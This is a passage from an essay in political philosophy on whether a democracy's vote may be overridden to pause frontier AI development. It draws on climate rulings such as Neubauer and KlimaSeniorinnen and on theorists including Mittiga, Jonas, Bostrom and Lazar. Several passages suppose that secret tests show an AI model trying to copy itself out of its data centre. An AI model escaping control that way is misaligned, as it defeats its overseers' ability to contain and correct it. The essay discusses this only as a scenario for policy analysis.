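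The fifth step is less secure than the others. In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, the philosopher McCarthy holds that people may sometimes use force against someone to prevent her from imposing a risk, and that governments may punish certain kinds of risky conduct. Police can stop a drunk driver without holding a referendum, but they act under a law that a legislature passed. If people have a right against risk, a company may wrong them by building a dangerous system, but it doesn't follow that a president may shut the company down after the voters and the legislature have refused to.

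The argument also depends on who judges the danger. Many of the 58 percent may have voted no because they think the chance of extinction is close to zero. If so, they have not agreed to gamble with anyone's life. Häggström replies that the developers should have to show that the risk is small, and that they have not done so. Yet the first *International AI Safety Report*, which a panel of experts published in January 2025, found that experts disagree greatly about the likelihood of losing control of AI, so officials could not simply cite the experts against these voters.

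### If each person may refuse

A right to refuse risk seems to forbid too much. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small the chance of violating someone's rights must be before imposing that chance no longer violates them. If any chance is too much, anyone could forbid her neighbours to drive or to heat their houses with coal. Hansson calls the result a society of stalemates. The philosopher Steigleder likewise concludes that a right against risk needs qualification, because it would otherwise drastically restrict freedom.

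The obvious way to qualify this view is to apply it only to risks above a certain probability. Nozick saw a problem with this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses. In the natural rights tradition, stealing a penny violates the owner's rights just as stealing a fortune does. A theory with no minimum harm for a rights violation has no obvious basis for a minimum probability, so the threshold has to be justified on grounds outside the theory.

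Any fixed limit on acceptable risk also has to account for repeated risks. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 percent chance of extinction from continued AI development, and he named this kind of personal limit the "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying it to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 percent risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be slightly under one half. Several companies release models every few months, so a limit makes sense only for the whole programme of development. No single company controls that programme, which is a reason for the law to set the limit.

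In *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition*, the philosopher Martin Smith considers not only how probable a harm is but also how abnormal it would be. When a careful driver hits a pedestrian, people look for a special explanation, such as a burst tyre. When someone plays Russian roulette with a stranger's head, the shot needs no more explanation than the click. Adding chambers to the revolver makes the shot less likely, but it still needs no special explanation. By this standard, if engineers do not understand why their AI system stays under control, its escape might call for no special explanation either, and they would then wrong the people they endanger even if the probability was fairly low.

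Häggström himself gives up the individual veto because he accepts that it would have stopped most of the technological progress that made the world rich. He asks instead for "democratically legitimate collective consent" from an electorate that understands the risk and votes in elections where AI is a central issue. This saves the argument from absurdity but weakens it, because if a well-informed majority can consent on behalf of everyone, the outvoted 42 percent can no longer object that they personally did not consent. They can still demand a better vote than the one they lost, and perhaps a larger one.

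### Whose consent counts

The case for letting more people vote rests on the all-affected principle, which holds that people should be able to influence collective decisions that affect them (Fung and Gray 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). The political theorist Robert Goodin takes this idea furthest in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*. He argues that nobody can know whom a decision will affect until they know what the decision is, which depends partly on who votes. He would therefore include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which means giving nearly everyone in the world a say on nearly everything.

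Goodin's principle, that everyone a decision might affect should have a say in it, sounds impractical for a town's parking rules, but a system that might kill everyone does affect everyone. About 155 million people voted in the American election of 2024, and a bare majority of them is roughly 1 percent of the world's population. On Goodin's principle, Americans who voted to accept the risk would be a tiny minority deciding for the rest.

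However, a pause also affects the whole world, including a patient in Lagos whom an American model might have helped. The all-affected principle therefore gives foreigners a say over a pause, and it does not support the claim that only building AI needs authorization. The principle also does not settle how much each vote should count. The political theorists Angell and Huseby examine the proposal that a person's voting weight should rise with her stake in a decision. A child with eighty years ahead of her would then count for more than a man of ninety, though he might claim the larger stake if he expected AI to cure him.

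Besides enlarging the electorate, a democracy can protect the outvoted by limiting what a majority may choose. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, argues that an ideal democracy could let everyone vote but would still have to limit what they may vote on, for reasons internal to democracy. A ban on abolishing elections is a familiar example. A similar argument could apply to extinction, which would eliminate the voters as well as the elections. But it would cover only decisions that really risk extinction, and people dispute whether frontier AI development does.

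### The people a pause might fail to save

The other main objection is that a pause would also lead to deaths. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the danger from AI to a wide audience, makes this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He observes that 170,000 people die every day and that superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He compares humanity to a heart patient who will die without surgery and may die during it, and calculates that even high odds of catastrophe can be worth accepting. If he is right, the builders could say that they satisfy Hansson's demand, because the gamble raises the life expectancy of the people it endangers.

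A heart patient, though, decides for herself whether to have the operation. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström replies to Bostrom that "a solid majority of the world's population" should consent before anyone takes such a step. He also expects that most people would refuse even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to a thousand, although he cites no survey. They may prefer a normal lifespan and a world their grandchildren can inherit to a longer expected life.

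A government that enforces a pause uses force against people who are trying to produce a cure, so it cannot excuse any resulting deaths by saying that disease caused them. Someone who holds back a lifeguard cannot excuse himself by saying that the swimmer died from drowning. A better defence of a pause comes from a case that the British philosopher Philippa Foot described in 1984. A driver on his way to rescue five people finds the road blocked by someone trapped on it. He must not drive over that person, because the five people's urgent need for help does not permit him to kill someone else. In the same way, sick people have a strong claim to medical research, but not to research that risks the lives of everyone else.

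The comparison is imperfect because the AI developer would not be certain to kill anyone, and the patients would be among both those endangered and those saved. If the danger were one in a million and the pause lasted thirty years, it would be hard to deny that a dying patient had a complaint. A pause therefore needs a justification too, though this is easier to give when the risk is large and the pause is short. Nozick held that people who forbid a risky activity for their own safety must compensate those whom the ban disadvantages. By that principle, a country that paused AI would owe its patients a serious effort to find cures by other means, which it could start funding on the first day of the pause.

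### Children and people not yet born

About three in ten people alive today are under 18 and cannot vote in most countries. The argument clearly applies to them, because they already exist and have more years to lose than the adults who decide for them. Parents vote partly with their children in mind, but nothing obliges a majority to do so.

The unborn are far more numerous and much harder to account for. Häggström cites a conservative estimate by Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people might yet live on Earth. If each counted as much as a living voter, a one in a million chance of extinction would mean ten billion lives lost on average, and no benefit to the present generation could outweigh that. Häggström does not rely on such reasoning, which he calls an impractical detour because a threat to people now alive is reason enough to act. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom also leaves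 future generations aside, but he does so to see what is best for existing people, and he acknowledges that other important factors would bear on the right timeline. He showed in an earlier paper that if only the total number of lives matters, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely.

It is hard to explain how the unborn could have a right against extinction. People born in 2100 into a hotter climate will be able to complain about what their ancestors did, but if humanity dies out in 2030, nobody will be born in 2100 to complain. Some philosophers conclude that extinction wrongs only the people it kills. Others, following Derek Parfit, think the loss of all later generations would be by far the worst part of extinction, even though it would wrong no particular person. Only the second group can cite that loss as a reason to override a present majority.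 Both groups can appeal to future people if AI instead leaves humanity alive but permanently powerless, because those descendants would exist and be worse off.

Even then, somebody has to speak for future people, who cannot dismiss a spokesman who gets their wishes wrong. An official with a veto on behalf of 10¹⁶ people would in effect rule the country. Existing institutions have much less power. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who advises public bodies and reviews their decisions but cannot block them. Israel's parliament appointed a similar commissioner in 2001 and let the post lapse after one five-year term. Courts have gone further, mostly in disputes about climate change.

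### The Neubauer decision

In December 2019 Germany passed a Climate Change Act that required it to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 55 percent from 1990 levels by 2030. The act set yearly limits up to that date but contained little about later years. Several groups filed complaints with the Federal Constitutional Court, including young Germans such as the activist Luisa Neubauer, and people living in Bangladesh and Nepal.

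The court decided *Neubauer* on 24 March 2021, and the complainants won on narrower grounds than they had hoped. The judges did not find that parliament had breached its duty to protect life and health, because the constitution gives parliament wide discretion over how to do so. They objected to how the law spread the burden of cutting emissions over time. The emissions it permitted up to 2030 would have used up most of the carbon dioxide Germany could emit while keeping its climate commitments. Those who were young in 2021 would then have had to cut emissions so sharply in the 2030s that nearly every part of their lives would have suffered. The court held that the generous limits before 2030 already threatened their future freedom, and gave parliament until the end of 2022 to set out how emissions would fall after 2030.

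Parliament acted much sooner. In June 2021 it raised the 2030 target to 65 percent and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. It remained free to change course, and in 2024 it loosened the act by replacing binding yearly targets for each economic sector with a combined account across sectors.

The judges also explained why they could interfere with an elected parliament. Germany's constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, with responsibility towards future generations. The court reasoned that politics runs on short electoral cycles and that the people climate change will affect most have no voice in it yet. It did not give the unborn enforceable rights; the complainants won as living people with decades ahead of them. Children could use the same reasoning against an AI policy that left them unable to govern themselves later, without anyone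 first having to settle what is owed to people who may never exist. Their case would be harder to prove, because scientists can estimate the remaining carbon budget but nobody has a comparable estimate of how much AI capability is safe.

### KlimaSeniorinnen and the Swiss voters

*KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* comes closer to a clash between a court and a popular vote. KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women, argued that heatwaves endangered its members in particular and that the government was doing too little about climate change. It petitioned the Swiss authorities in 2016, lost in the Swiss courts, and took the case to the European Court of Human Rights in 2020. While the case was pending there, the government tried to tighten the country's main climate law, but 51.6 percent of voters rejected the new version in a referendum on 13 June 2021.

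On 9 April 2024 the court's Grand Chamber ruled against Switzerland by 16 votes to 1. It held that the right to respect for private and family life, in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, includes a right to effective state protection against serious harm from climate change. Switzerland had missed its own emissions target for 2020, had not worked out how much it could still emit, and had left a gap in its legislation after the referendum. The court also found unanimously that the Swiss courts had failed to take the association's complaint seriously. It rejected the claims of four individual women because they had not shown that climate change affected them severely enough, a requirement meant to keep out general complaints about policy.

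On the referendum, the judges wrote that "democracy cannot be reduced to the will of the majority of the electorate". They added that courts complement the democratic process but cannot replace legislatures. They therefore gave Switzerland little latitude over whether to set adequate targets but a great deal over how to meet them. They also noted that future generations will bear growing burdens and cannot take part in today's decisions. The only dissenter, the British judge Tim Eicke, thought the majority had exceeded the court's powers under the convention.

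Most Swiss legislators agreed with him. In June 2024 both chambers of parliament, the lower house by 111 votes to 72, adopted declarations accusing the court of judicial activism and saying that Switzerland was already doing enough. The government took a similar position in August and also objected to the court's decision to let associations sue over the climate, but it did not propose leaving the convention. In March 2025 the Committee of Ministers, in which the member governments supervise compliance with the court's judgments, asked Switzerland for further evidence that its climate laws rested on a proper calculation of its emissions, and kept the case open. In October 2025 the Strasbourg court ruled unanimously in Norway's favour in a dispute about oil exploration licences, so the Swiss judgment has not put the court in charge of every country's energy policy.

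The ruling conflicted with Swiss voters' decisions less than its critics suggest. In 2021 voters rejected one set of climate measures, including higher charges on fuel and flights, but they did not vote to abandon climate protection. In June 2023, before the ruling, 59.1 percent of voters approved a different law, which commits Switzerland to net zero emissions by 2050. A ruling that required a pause on AI after a referendum had rejected any pause would conflict with voters more directly.

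A similar lawsuit about AI is conceivable in Europe, since Google DeepMind is based in London and the United Kingdom is a party to the convention. The duty to protect life also covers dangers that private companies create, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states already have an international obligation to regulate AI. If the court followed its Swiss reasoning, it might require the government to assess the danger and adopt a credible plan. It would probably not order a pause, because it would leave the choice of means to the government. American judges would be less receptive. In *Juliana v. United States*, a federal appeals court dismissed a climate case by young people in 2020 because it thought the remedy lay with the elected branches, and the Supreme Court declined to revive the case in March 2025.

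### Whether judges should have the last word

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron would object to any court that overrode the vote. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), he imagines a society with fair elections, decent courts and a general commitment to individual rights, whose members disagree in good faith about what those rights require. Someone has to settle the disagreement, and Waldron thinks it is unclear whether judges reach better answers than legislators. Judges who disagree also decide by majority vote, so giving them the question keeps majority rule but limits the vote to about nine people, and citizens can fairly ask why those people's votes should count for more than their own.

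His argument applies closely to AI. Supporters of a pause appeal to a right not to face extinction caused by other people, while opponents appeal to the freedom to do research or to a patient's hope of a cure. Reasonable people weigh these claims differently, and a court that ruled on how to balance them would have expertise in law but not in machine learning or in deciding how much risk is worth taking.

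Among defenders of judicial review, Ronald Dworkin argued in *Freedom's Law* (1996) that majority rule deserves respect only among people whom the government treats as equals, so a court that restores equal treatment takes nothing away from democracy. John Hart Ely's *Democracy and Distrust* (1980) gives courts the narrower job of keeping the political process open and protecting people shut out of it. Children and future generations are shut out more completely than any adult minority. Ely's reasoning therefore supports a court that makes a legislature consider their interests, but not obviously one that decides the outcome, since nobody elected the judges to speak for the unborn either.

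Richard Fallon's *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review* (2008) comes closest to the argument about risk. Fallon grants that judges may be no wiser than legislators. But if violating a right is worse than protecting one too generously, he argues, a law that might violate rights should take effect only when both the legislature and the courts approve it. Supporters of a pause reason in the same way when they would rather delay a safe system than release a lethal one. The argument works less well when important rights are at stake on both sides, because a second veto then protects one group at the expense of the other. It also applies to laws that a legislature has passed. If the legislature has declined to stop the laboratories, a court has no law to strike down and would have to order the legislature to act, which is a larger intrusion.

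The German and Swiss cases suggest an arrangement that Waldron could more easily accept. The judges found that the state had failed in a duty, and the elected legislature then decided what to do about it. But this process may be too slow for AI. The Swiss women waited more than seven years between their first petition and the judgment, while Amodei's warning about AI agents concerned only the next 6 to 12 months.

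## The view that survival can justify suspending democratic procedure

When a danger is months away, a seven-year lawsuit is too slow to stop it, but an executive order can take effect the same day. Suppose that in the referendum case, the secret tests show a new model trying to copy itself out of its data centre, and the president orders a halt. She cannot cite the vote or a court ruling to justify the order, so her defenders have to argue that a government's duty to keep people alive comes before its duty to do what they voted for.

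### Hobbes, Locke and Rossiter

Thomas Hobbes gave the most sweeping version of this argument in *Leviathan* (1651). Without a power strong enough to keep the peace, he thought, people live in a war of all against all, so they should accept any ruler who can end it. He admitted that unlimited power would sometimes harm the innocent but considered the lack of it much worse. His theory supports the president less than it first appears to, because it allows that the people may be sovereign, and an official who defies a sovereign people is a rebel.

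John Locke wanted limited government, but in the *Second Treatise* (1689) he gave the executive a "prerogative" to act for the public good without the law's permission, and sometimes against the law. He argued that legislatures are slow and cannot foresee everything. An official may, for example, pull down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading. Locke thought this power rested on the people's acquiescence, and a president who has just lost a referendum can hardly claim to have that.

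The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter studied emergency rule in ancient Rome and four modern democracies. In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948) he concluded that no sacrifice is too great for democracy, "least of all the temporary sacrifice of democracy itself". His model was the Roman dictator, who was appointed by a consul and normally had to step down within six months. Rossiter insisted that the person who will hold emergency power must not decide whether it is needed or when it ends. The president in the example breaks the first rule when she signs the order.

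### Mittiga's argument

The political theorist Mittiga gives the fullest recent version of this view in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* (American Political Science Review, 2021). The article is about the climate, but its premises are general.

He starts from the claim that no government is legitimate unless it keeps its citizens safe. It must secure food, water and shelter, repel invaders, provide disaster relief and prevent avoidable catastrophes. He calls this foundational legitimacy. A government that is peaceful today but is actively undermining its future security already falls short. By this standard, a government that let its companies build a lethal system would fail even if nobody had died yet.

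To be legitimate, a government must normally do more than keep people safe. It must also use its power in ways that are acceptable, in principle, to everyone subject to it, a requirement Mittiga calls contingent legitimacy. Most people today think this requires democracy and individual rights. But Mittiga points out that people once judged rulers by their religion or ancestry, and that the seventeenth-century writer Robert Filmer traced the right to rule to Adam. Since these standards have changed before, he expects them to change again.

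In ordinary times a government can both keep its people safe and respect democratic procedure and individual rights. In an emergency, elections, court hearings or individual rights may delay the response until it is too late. Mittiga cites Abraham Lincoln, who suspended habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention, during the Civil War. He also cites the democracies that postponed elections and restricted movement during the COVID-19 pandemic, often without anyone concluding that their governments had lost the right to rule.

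When the two demands conflict, he gives priority to safety. He argues that foundational legitimacy concerns living, while contingent legitimacy concerns living well, which is impossible without living. A democracy also cannot survive the collapse of its society. He concludes that a government may relax or suspend democratic procedures and rights when, and to the extent that, this is necessary to meet a serious and credible threat. On his view, a government that fails to protect its citizens is illegitimate however democratic it is.

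The step from "necessary for" to "more important than" needs further support. People must be alive to enjoy freedom, yet they reasonably accept some danger for its sake, for example by refusing a curfew that would prevent a few murders. Brinkmann (2025), reviewing Mittiga's 2024 book *Climate Change as Political Catastrophe*, thinks the argument is plausible when the threat is total catastrophe but incomplete when it is merely dire. People then have to weigh one good against another, and the fact that one is a precondition of the rest does not settle which matters more. Extinction is a total catastrophe, so the argument fits the worst fears about AI better than it fits most climate damage. It gives little support to a president who fears the hundreds of billions of dollars in losses that Amodei described.

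### If the majority votes no

Mittiga asks what should happen if a majority decides democratically not to address an emerging existential threat. He defends the plausibility of this scenario by pointing to how many people fought mask rules during the pandemic. Later in the article, he suggests that governments might create institutions that could overturn referendum results against carbon taxes or other necessary climate policies. Governments might also censor climate disinformation and bar people with a record of climate denial from public office. His case for these measures depends on whether they are really necessary. He leaves open whether authoritarian governments protect the environment better than democratic ones, and notes some evidence that more deliberative democracies do better.

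Mittiga also says he means the argument as a warning, not an endorsement of authoritarianism. He argues that people who don't want emergencies that only authoritarian power can solve should prevent them while ordinary politics still can. This describes his motives fairly, and Brinkmann reads the later book in the same way. But Mittiga is still committed to the claim that suspending democracy would be legitimate if nothing else could avert the catastrophe. His critics dispute that claim, including Lazar and Wallace in a 2025 exchange with him.

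Even if he is right, people might not have a moral duty to obey the order. He sets aside whether citizens have a duty to obey a legitimate government, so an engineer could accept his whole argument and still wonder whether she had to stop work.

### Jonas on tyranny and the useful lie

There is a similar dispute over Hans Jonas, a German-Jewish philosopher who left Germany after the Nazis took power. His book *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979, in English 1984) argues that the living must not gamble with the existence of humanity. In its political chapters, he asks which kind of government could impose the necessary restraint. He sees an advantage in autocracy, because rulers who need no prior consent can order sacrifices that the people affected would never have voted for. *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) quotes him as saying that this tyranny would be "well-intentioned,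 well-informed" and "possessed of the right insights".

Jonas also considered mass deception, which he called a dangerous game but thought might eventually be all that politics had to offer. He had in mind the "noble lie" in Plato's *Republic*, a myth that persuades citizens to accept their place in the city. If people cannot bear the truth, Jonas wrote, "the good lie must do service". He then wondered whether this underestimated people, since the grim truth might also inspire them, and he called that the better hope.

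Scholars disagree about whether Jonas recommended any of this. Dinneen thinks Jonas described a future tyranny as a warning, so that people would restrain themselves before tyranny became necessary. This was part of Jonas's wider method of using fear to discover what matters. Dinneen reports that Kerry Whiteside finds an authoritarian programme in the book. Chernilo (2017), in *Responsibility*, takes a position between the two. In his view, Jonas opposed openly authoritarian regimes but sided with technocracy and central planning as a lesser evil, partly because he wrongly believed that socialist countries used scarce resources more efficiently.

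Both readings have support in the text. Jonas wanted people to restrain themselves "freely if possible, compelled if necessary", which is both a warning and a conditional recommendation. *Ist das „Prinzip Verantwortung“ noch aktuell?* (Nielsen-Sikora, 2015) quotes another passage from the book, in which Jonas observed that a dictatorship set up to bring about a utopia tempts its rulers to extreme means. He was attacking Marxist utopians, but rulers who believed they were saving the human species could feel the same temptation.

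Chernilo adds an objection on Jonas's own terms. Jonas wanted to preserve a humanity that can govern itself, and if self-government is what makes the future worth saving, he should not have been so quick to give it up in the present. The objection is weaker against a pause of a few months, since a brief loss of self-government may be justified if it preserves self-government for centuries. Even brief deception is harder to excuse, because a government that exaggerated its test results to win support for a pause would leave voters unable to judge whether the emergency was real and give them good reason to distrust the next warning.

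### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom reached a related conclusion without starting from legitimacy. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) he compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it, and nobody knows how to un-invent a technology. As an example, he imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. Nuclear bombs turned out to be much harder to build, but nobody knew this in advance.

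Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, the world cannot reliably solve problems that require all states to cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that someone will want almost any given outcome.

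If only one person in a million would use an easy bomb, that would still be about eight thousand people. Punishing them afterwards would not save the cities, so the police would have to stop every one of them beforehand. Bostrom's example of such policing is a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software screens the recordings, and officers step in when it flags something. Other black balls would tempt governments instead of individuals, for example a weapon that gave an advantage to whoever struck first. Preventing their use would require global governance strong enough to overrule any state.

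Bostrom claimed that nobody could confidently reject the hypothesis, but he did not claim to know that it is true. He acknowledged that the same powers could protect a despot from rebellion. He doubted that the world could stop technological development in general, though he thought that slowing the most dangerous technologies might help. His 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence emphasises the lives that would be lost through delay, which shows that he does not think the hypothesis settles the case for a pause.

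Parliaments could vote for both the policing and the global institution, so this argument does not require cancelling elections. It conflicts with democracy when an electorate rejects them. If a single country outside the system could destroy everyone, the others cannot safely let its voters opt out. A pause does not need mass surveillance as long as inspectors can monitor large data centres, but if superintelligence ever became cheap to train, Bostrom's reasoning would justify something close to the surveillance state that Hodak warned about.

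### Rule by experts

A milder proposal keeps elections but gives experts the final word on some questions. Mittiga describes this as a standard of legitimacy that climate change may be bringing about, not as an emergency measure. Experts might only advise, or they might hold a veto. He imagines a "Supreme Court of Climate Experts" that could revise or strike down laws that make the crisis worse. An equivalent for AI would have little legislation to strike down, so it would instead have to approve training runs and refuse those it thought too dangerous, whatever voters had said.

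The philosopher David Estlund, who coined the word "epistocracy" for rule by those who know, replies in *Democratic Authority* (2008): "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He grants that some people know more than others about what should be done, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. He argues that power over others needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and that reasonable people will not agree on who the experts are. Any group picked for its education may also share biases that cancel out what it knows. AI experts would be hard to pick fairly, since so many have worked for the companies they would judge.

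Legislatures often delegate decisions to experts. A drug regulator can refuse a medicine that most people want, but the legislature created the regulator and can overrule or abolish it. An AI agency would be epistocracy in Estlund's sense if its experts' refusal stood even after voters had tried to reverse it, but not if the legislature kept the same powers over it.

Estlund himself allows that someone can have authority without a vote. After a plane crash, he suggests, a flight attendant who orders a passenger to help with the wounded has authority over him even if he refuses to accept it, because refusing would be wrong. The president could claim similar authority. But unlike the crash, which everyone there can see, the disaster the president wants to prevent has not happened, and many of the 58 percent doubt that it will.

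### The conditions applied to a pause

Mittiga does not think an emergency justifies unchecked power. Drawing on theories of just war and political violence, he suggests that emergency measures should be necessary, proportionate and have a reasonable chance of success. He mentions transparency and accountability only in passing, as further standards that could be defended. All five standards matter for a pause, but some are much easier to meet than others.

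Necessity means that no other viable option could meet the threat at the required speed or scale. By that test there was no case for suspending democratic procedure in the United States in autumn 2026. Most adults already told pollsters that AI was moving too fast. The obstacles were Congress, which had not acted, and the president, who did not want to slow down and would have received the emergency powers. Senators who wanted a pause could also have changed the 60-vote rule by a simple majority, which would have been politically difficult but democratic. The referendum case is closer, but the government could still show voters its test results and ask them again. Necessity therefore supports a halt only for as long as that takes, unless the danger is so near that the halt has to come first.

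Mittiga uses the Chilean protests of 2019 as an example of false necessity. The government sent militarized police against students protesting a metro fare increase. The violence set off much larger protests, and the government declared an emergency in response. Mittiga argues that the emergency measures were illegitimate because the government had caused the danger itself and had peaceful ways to end it. By the same reasoning, a president who had been pressing AI laboratories to go faster would have to stop before she could call a decree pausing development necessary.

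Whether a pause has a reasonable chance of success depends on what it is for. A stop of a few weeks might let engineers find out why one model tried to escape. A stop meant to prevent superintelligence altogether fails if another country builds it, which one president's decree cannot prevent. At home, voters who rejected a pause can elect someone who will lift it, so a president who wants it to last ten years against their will must win them over or interfere with later elections. Winning them over would eventually make the suspension of democratic procedure unnecessary, while interfering with elections would turn a limited order about computer chips into a dictatorship.

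Proportionality allows emergency power only to the extent the crisis requires and only in the areas that bear on it. A decree that only stops large training runs fits this standard well. It would directly affect a handful of companies, and most people would notice it far less than they noticed a lockdown. It would give nobody a reason to postpone an election or censor people who think the danger is imaginary. The harm grows with time, however, because sick people wait longer for treatments that AI might have helped to find, so a decree that was proportionate in its first month might no longer be so in its third year.

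Transparency is harder, because the evidence may be dangerous to publish. A full account of how a model got out of its data centre could show others how to repeat the escape. But if the government says only that it knows something alarming, the public cannot tell a real emergency from an invented one. The government could publish the standard it applies, such as a test that a model must fail before officials may stop work on it and pass before work resumes. It could also show the details in confidence to judges and opposition legislators.

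Accountability requires that somebody other than the president can examine the order and end it. This matters more for AI than for most emergencies because, if private laboratories must stop while the military or a favoured company continues, the president may soon have sole access to the country's most capable systems. A Roman dictator who outstayed his six-month term, by contrast, still had to face citizens with the same weapons as his soldiers. A legislature that permits a pause by decree would therefore have to make it cover the government's own projects.

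### What counts as safe enough

Brinkmann questions whether safety can be separated from acceptability. Every society tolerates some crime and disorder, and how much to tolerate is a political question. So are the questions of how much climate risk people should run and what they should give up to reduce it. These questions seem to belong to contingent legitimacy, the part that emergencies are supposed to override. In the referendum case, a voter who would accept a 2 percent chance of extinction for the sake of faster medicine disagrees with the president about what is worth risking. If she overrules him in the name of safety, she is only replacing his view of acceptable risk with her own.

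Brinkmann also notes a gap in Mittiga's definition concerning harm caused by other countries. The definition requires a government to have the power as well as the will to protect its people, so Bangladesh's government might lose legitimacy because of climate change it did little to cause. Applied to AI, the definition has the even odder implication that hardly any government would be legitimate, because so few could stop somebody else from building a superintelligence.

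Poscharsky also argues, in *Democratic Legitimacy despite climate Emergency*, that safety cannot be the sole foundation of legitimacy, because rulers need the right information to keep people safe. Poscharsky thinks that including people in decisions is crucial to dealing with the climate crisis. The same concern applies to AI, where much of what outsiders know comes from independent testers and employees who speak up. A government that punished dissent would hear less from them. But a pause that stopped only large training runs would not silence anybody, and Mittiga could answer that rulers can gather information without giving everyone a vote.

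Mittiga could probably best answer Brinkmann by narrowing what foundational legitimacy covers. Brinkmann reports that Mittiga's 2024 book describes political catastrophe as scarcity so extreme that people can meet their basic needs only by denying others theirs. No culture regards that as an acceptable way to live, and extinction is worse. Mittiga could therefore claim priority only for preventing the end of politics, and leave crime rates and other ordinary dangers to the political process.

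That settles which harms count but not how likely they must be, and people disagree about AI mostly over the likelihood. Mittiga could add that some probabilities, say one in four, are too high for any reasonable person to accept. Most voters who believed that figure would presumably vote for the pause. If they vote against it, they most likely don't believe the figure, and the president is then claiming to know the facts better than they do. That brings back Estlund's question about what makes her boss. She has a good answer if the danger will arrive before she can show anyone her evidence, but that answer no longer works once legislators and voters have seen the evidence and had time to decide.

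## The view that democratic procedure must hold even in a catastrophe

In *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation*, Lazar and Wallace (2025) rest their case against emergency rule on the point that a government with time to show its evidence to voters and legislators also has time to ask them for a law. Nomi Lazar is a political theorist at the University of Ottawa, and Jeremy Wallace studies Chinese politics at Johns Hopkins University. Their essay, published in the *Journal of Democracy*, is about climate change, and Mittiga is one of the main writers they criticize.

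### Sudden dangers and long ones

Lazar and Wallace accept that democracies need emergency powers, but only for urgent dangers that are also sudden and temporary, because ordinary legislation would come too late for these or make no sense. A flood is one example. Climate change is urgent, but it has been building for decades and will last for decades more, so they conclude that "there is time to make laws".

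Defenders of this view think that people who still want emergency powers believe democracy will not deal with the danger, rather than that it cannot, and that they are therefore rejecting democracy. This applies to the president in the referendum case unless the model is about to escape, because the voters could have approved a pause and chose not to.

Lazar and Wallace also distinguish a crisis from an emergency. Anyone can call something a crisis, but a legal emergency exists only once the proper authority declares it under set criteria. By late 2024, 2,364 governments at various levels had declared climate emergencies, typically without legal effect. Lazar and Wallace fear that this teaches people to ignore the word, and that fewer will therefore leave when a wildfire approaches. AI campaigners who call every new model an emergency run a similar risk.

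On this view, a legal emergency changes when democratic decisions are made but does not abolish them. Officials act first, and then legislators, judges and eventually voters review what they did. A president who uses emergency powers to escape that review is seeking authoritarian rule, even if a statute lets her issue the first order.

Lazar and Wallace take their historical warning from Germany's Weimar Republic. In 1932 its parliament passed five laws while the president issued 66 emergency decrees. They argue that such habits made rule by decree seem normal and smoothed the way for Hitler, whose government had civil liberties suspended the day after the Reichstag fire of February 1933. They compare overused emergency powers to a loaded gun left on a table. However, Weimar's chancellors turned to decrees after they could no longer find a majority in parliament, so the decrees were partly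 a result of a democracy that had already stopped working. The warning holds even without the Weimar example, because a president who stopped AI training by decree after losing a referendum would show her successor that a decree can overturn the result.

On the People Power Politics Podcast, Lazar adds that people who want a strong ruler for the sake of one policy commit what she calls the "temporal fallacy": they forget that they will still have to live with him once the policy is in place. Rivals will fight over the power he has gathered, and subordinates will hide bad news from him. The essay cites Chinese officials who switch off air-quality monitors when pollution rises. A laboratory manager who answered to an unaccountable pause authority might likewise keep quiet about an alarming test result.

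### Mittiga's asteroid

In *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, a reply in the same issue, Mittiga (2025) agrees with much of this. He also thinks emergency powers must be necessary, and he took his limits on them partly from Lazar's earlier work. He denies that he supports authoritarian regimes, rule by experts, or a ban on holding office for people with unorthodox climate views. His earlier article did not recommend such measures, but it discussed them as ones that a threatened government might legitimately take, which is more than Lazar and Wallace would allow.

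Mittiga rejects the condition that an emergency must be sudden and temporary, which he finds ad hoc. Suppose scientists discover an asteroid that will very probably hit Earth by the end of the century and could destroy civilization and most life. Countries can prevent the collision only by acting together on a large scale, starting now and continuing for decades. The danger is not sudden and the measures would not be temporary, yet Mittiga thinks this is an emergency that could justify special legal powers.

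The asteroid example shows that a slow danger can be as grave as a fast one, but it does not show that anyone has to bypass a legislature, since several decades are enough to pass laws, raise taxes and build a spacecraft. Emergency powers would become tempting only if legislatures refused to act, so the earlier distinction between legislatures that cannot act and those that will not applies here too. Mittiga thinks the record on climate makes this distinction less important. States committed themselves to act in 1992, but annual global emissions have since grown by more than 50 percent, so the fact that governments could still pass a law is weak evidence that they will.

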